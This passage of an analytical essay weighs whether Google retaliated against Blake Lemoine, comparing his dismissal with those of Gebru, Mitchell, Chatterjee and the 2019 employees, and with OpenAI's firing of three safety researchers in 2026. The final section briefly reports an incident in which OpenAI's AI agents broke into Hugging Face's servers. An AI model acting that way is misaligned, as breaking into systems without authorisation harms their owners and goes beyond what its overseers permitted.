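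The act might still have given someone like him another way to raise a concern. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. They must normally share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. These duties apply only to the dangers and violations that SB 53 covers, so a report about a chatbot's feelings would not trigger them.

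### Legal action by Lemoine

After his dismissal, Lemoine told the BBC that he was getting legal advice, and Computing reported that he was considering starting an AI business focused on video games. There is no known record of a lawsuit or official complaint by him against Google over the dismissal, so there is no known ruling on whether it was lawful. He could have complained to an agency or settled privately without publicity. Without a court case, Google has never had to disclose publicly which breaches it had identified by 6 June.

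## Earlier dismissals at Google as a test of the claimed pattern

Google's treatment of earlier critics is one of the few other clues to its motive. In his post, Lemoine presented himself as the latest in a line of AI ethicists whom Google had forced out, after Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. If Google singled out ethicists, Gebru's and Mitchell's cases should resemble his and differ from those of other employees who came into conflict with the company.

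### Timnit Gebru and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Gebru joined Google in 2018 and led the Ethical AI team with Mitchell. In 2020 she and Mitchell wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with several co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender. "Stochastic Parrots" argues that very large language models are expensive, use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudices from their training text, and produce fluent sentences without understanding them. A "stochastic" (random) parrot is a program that strings words together by probability, without regard to their meaning.

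Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She replied that she would remove her own name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and made its review process more transparent. Otherwise, she said, she would work out a leaving date with the company. She wrote to an internal mailing list for women in her division, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices". On 2 December 2020, Google told her that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately.

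Wired reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper was subpar and its authors had not followed the approval process. His main scientific objection was that they had ignored recent work on reducing bias and energy use. Gebru said that Google had fired her, and blamed racism, sexism and censorship.

Gebru has the better case in the dispute over whether she resigned. She had made a conditional offer to leave at a later date, and Google neither met the conditions nor waited for the date. By ending her job at once, Google made the decision itself. No court is known to have ruled on her departure.

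Kahn (2021) reported in *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* that close to 6,000 people, including 2,700 Google employees, signed an open letter supporting her. According to Fortune (2020), a group of the company's AI researchers also demanded that a vice president, Megan Kacholia, leave their reporting chain, writing that they had "lost trust in her as a leader". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ordered an investigation, after which Dean announced changes to how the company handles certain employees' departures. The announcement came close to an admission that Google had handled her exit badly, but not that it had punished her for the paper.

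### Margaret Mitchell and the copied files

Mitchell continued to lead the team and publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru and its record on diversity. In January 2021 she lost access to the corporate network. Google told Kahn that its systems had locked her out automatically after detecting that an account had copied thousands of files and shared them with several external accounts. According to sources inside Google, she had written a script to retrieve notes from her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory.

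Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February, about a month after the lockout. The company said an investigation had found that she violated its code of conduct and security policies, Fortune (2021) reported. Mitchell did not respond to Kahn's request for comment in January. In a June 2022 article about Lemoine, quoted by AlterNet, she and Gebru wrote that Google was "not pleased with" their paper and had then "very publicly fired" them both. No court is known to have ruled on her dismissal either.

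Google's explanation and Mitchell's may both be true. If the sources are right about the script, she copied the files to document discrimination, and Google could have been enforcing a real rule against an employee it also wanted to get rid of. Lemoine was in a similar position if, as he said, he gave a senator's office evidence of religious discrimination the day before his leave began.

### Critics outside the ethics team

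Google had cited data security when it dismissed other critics before it did so with Mitchell. On 25 November 2019 it dismissed four employees and explained the decision in a memo to all staff, which *Google Fires 4 Employees for Violating Data Security* (De Vynck, Bergen and Gallagher, 2019) printed in full. The security team wrote that the four had systematically searched for colleagues' work and distributed business information outside the scope of their jobs. It said that they had continued after the company reminded them of its policies, and that some of the information had then left Google. It also said that one had subscribed to the calendars of many colleagues outside their own work group and received notices of those colleagues' medical appointments and family activities.

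Google had first put at least two employees, Rebecca Rivers and Laurence Berland, on administrative leave. Rivers had protested against US Customs and Border Protection's trial of a Google cloud product, and Berland against YouTube's handling of hate speech. Both said they did not trust the official explanation. Rivers confirmed her dismissal on the day of the memo. Workers organising at Google called the dismissals "classic union busting dressed up in tech industry jargon".

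In December 2020 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the law on collective action at work, issued a complaint accusing Google of unlawfully dismissing Berland. Such a complaint follows an investigation by the board's staff, but it remains an accusation until a judge rules on it. It shows that officials outside Google had examined a data security explanation and found reason to doubt it. The law protects employees who act together, so it would have done little for Lemoine, who largely complained alone.

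Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager, had a dispute with Google about chip design. In June 2021, Google researchers published a paper in *Nature* reporting that their AI method could lay out the components of a chip faster and better than human experts. Chatterjee and three colleagues tested it against older methods. Chatterjee (2023) states in *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* that one academic program produced layouts with 26% better wire length while using about one hundred-thousandth of the computation. Google refused to publish their results, saying their paper did not meet its standards.

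Chatterjee told his superiors that the company's claims could defraud shareholders and another firm, which was negotiating a cloud computing deal with Google worth up to $120 million. Google gave him a written warning in 2021. Its employee relations staff cleared him of breaking policy in a second investigation that November but upheld the warning. A senior director later described the warning as a response to "baseless claims of fraud" and unprofessional criticism. In March 2022 he said he would take the matter to Pichai and the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Google dismissed him that month.

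Google declined to say publicly why it dismissed Chatterjee. Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* (2022) reports that Anna Goldie, one of the Nature paper's lead authors, said he had harassed her and her co-author for years by spreading misinformation about them, and that his lawyer denied it. In his lawsuit, Chatterjee alleges that Google admitted in a court declaration to disciplining and then dismissing him for raising concerns about fraud.

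Chatterjee sued under section 1102.5, the California whistleblower law that might also have covered some of Lemoine's complaints. Google argued that the dispute was a disagreement between scientists and therefore an internal matter. In July 2023 a judge tentatively rejected Google's request to dismiss the retaliation claims, reasoning that an internal personnel matter can also involve a report of unlawful conduct, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). The judge found that Chatterjee had adequately stated a case but did not decide whether his allegations were true.

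### How closely the cases match Lemoine's

| Case | Leave or lockout first | Google's public reason | Alleged disclosure outside Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four employees, 2019 | Leave for at least two | Data security violations | Internal emails and colleagues' details |
| Gebru, 2020 | No | She had resigned | None beyond submitting the paper |
| Mitchell, 2021 | Lockout of about a month | Code of conduct and security violations | Thousands of files |
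| Chatterjee, 2022 | None reported | None given | None; his lawyer denied that he leaked the paper |
| Lemoine, 2022 | Leave of 46 days | Employment and data security violations | Contacts with outsiders, then the LaMDA transcript |

Lemoine's case most resembles Mitchell's and those of the 2019 employees. Google investigated these employees and cited data security, after first removing at least some of them from their work or its network. Gebru's case, the best known of Lemoine's precedents, is a poor match on all of these points. The four 2019 employees lost their jobs after protests over border enforcement, hate speech and similar matters, so any pattern covers persistent internal critics in general, not just AI ethicists.

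However, a company that simply enforced its data rules would have much the same record of dismissals. Employees in a serious dispute with their employer have more reason than others to copy files or talk to outsiders, so they will break such rules more often. Critics would therefore be more common among people dismissed for data breaches than among employees in general.

In most cases the employee had also gone beyond criticism shortly before Google acted. Gebru had set conditions for staying, Mitchell had apparently copied files, and Chatterjee had said he would go to the board. Lemoine had involved a lawyer and politicians. Google seems to have tolerated a good deal of argument until an employee tried to pressure it. This fits Lemoine's claim of retaliation quite well, except that some forms of pressure break reasonable rules. Asking to see the board does not, which makes Chatterjee's dismissal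 harder to defend than Lemoine's.

Gebru, Mitchell and Chatterjee also raised different concerns from Lemoine's. They questioned the value or safety of technology that Google wanted to promote, and other experts took their arguments seriously. Patrick Madden, a chip design specialist at Binghamton University, told Reuters that the Nature paper was the first he had seen without a good point of comparison, according to Inquirer. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego later rebuilt the method and found that it did not beat established tools, although Google disputed their testing. Few experts supported Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was sentient, so his scientific claims were less of a threat to Google, though his contacts with Congress and the press could still harm the company.

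### Critics who kept their jobs

A list of publicised cases will exaggerate the risk of speaking up, because critics who keep their jobs rarely make news. On the day of the memo, Gebru attacked the 2019 dismissals in a tweet that De Vynck and colleagues reproduced, and she stayed at Google for another year. Chatterjee pressed his objections for well over a year before the company fired him.

The 2,700 employees who signed the letter supporting Gebru are a larger comparison group. Even if Google had dismissed 27 of them for signing, 99% would have kept their jobs. But signing a letter with thousands of colleagues is much safer than confronting an executive alone, as Lemoine did. Employees can also suffer retaliation without losing their jobs. Chatterjee alleges that a manager denied one of his co-authors a promotion because of time spent on the disputed chip paper.

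A better test would compare critics with other employees who had broken the same rules. Jeffrey Hirsch, a law professor and former labour board attorney, proposed this comparison for the 2019 cases, asking whether Google had fired other employees for the conduct described in its memo. If it had not, he said, Google would probably have to reinstate the four with back pay.

Suppose Google catches ten critics sharing internal files and dismisses nine of them. If it also catches 40 employees who have never criticised it and dismisses 36, it has treated both groups alike, because it dismissed 90% of each. If it dismisses only four of the 40, critics are nine times as likely to lose their jobs for the same breach, which is strong evidence of retaliation. Newspapers would probably report the nine critics' dismissals in both cases and ignore the other employees. Google has not published such figures,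 and said in its 2019 memo only that such breaches were rare.

The publicised cases are also few and not fully independent. Mitchell's clash with Google grew out of Gebru's, so the two are weaker evidence of a pattern than two separate disputes would be. They still have some value, because a company that ended Gebru's job during an argument over a critical paper could plausibly have wanted Lemoine gone for his views. But Google's treatment of other people cannot show what its managers knew or intended on 6 June 2022.

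### Gebru and Mitchell's response to Lemoine

Gebru and Mitchell, who rejected Lemoine's conclusion about LaMDA, wrote in their Washington Post article that his claim was "exactly what we had warned would happen", according to AlterNet. They argued that people read intentions into anything that seems human, and that a program trained on enough text can produce sentences coherent enough to suggest a mind. Mitchell also wrote on Twitter that systems like LaMDA do not develop intent but are "modeling how people express communicative intent in the form of text strings", as quoted in Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*.

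They also accused technology companies of promoting, for profit, the idea that AI can reason and understand, and of collecting data without consent and relying on exploited labour. They argued that calling a product sentient shifts the blame for any harm it does from its maker to "an independent being". On that view, Lemoine's claim helped Google avoid responsibility, even though he meant it as a criticism.

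They described his suspension briefly, writing that Google had put him on leave for violating its confidentiality policy when he "reached out to external experts". In the passages AlterNet quoted, they did not call his leave retaliation, although they said that Google had fired them after their own warnings. Their silence is not evidence against his claim, but he could not cite them in support of it.

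### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

A similar dispute arose at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, four years later. The company dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Korbak and Balesni had helped OpenAI investigate an incident that July in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

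In a letter published on 8 October, the three said the abrupt dismissals were discouraging open disagreement about safety. They feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported their allegation that the company's reasons were pretexts. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had not abandoned its safety commitments.

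Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that each of the three gave a separate account. Korbak said OpenAI had objected, only verbally, to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had asked to examine the Hugging Face incident. He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and said talking to it was his job. Wang said the company had accused her of accessing an executive's email, although it had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

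OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not disclose the specifics. Google's explanation in 2022 was similarly hard for outsiders to check. The researchers have a stronger case than Lemoine on one point, because OpenAI had assigned Korbak to deal with METR, whereas Lemoine chose his outside contacts himself. Korbak could still have told METR more than the assignment allowed. Wang's account should be easier to check, since a request to the IT department would normally leave a dated record.
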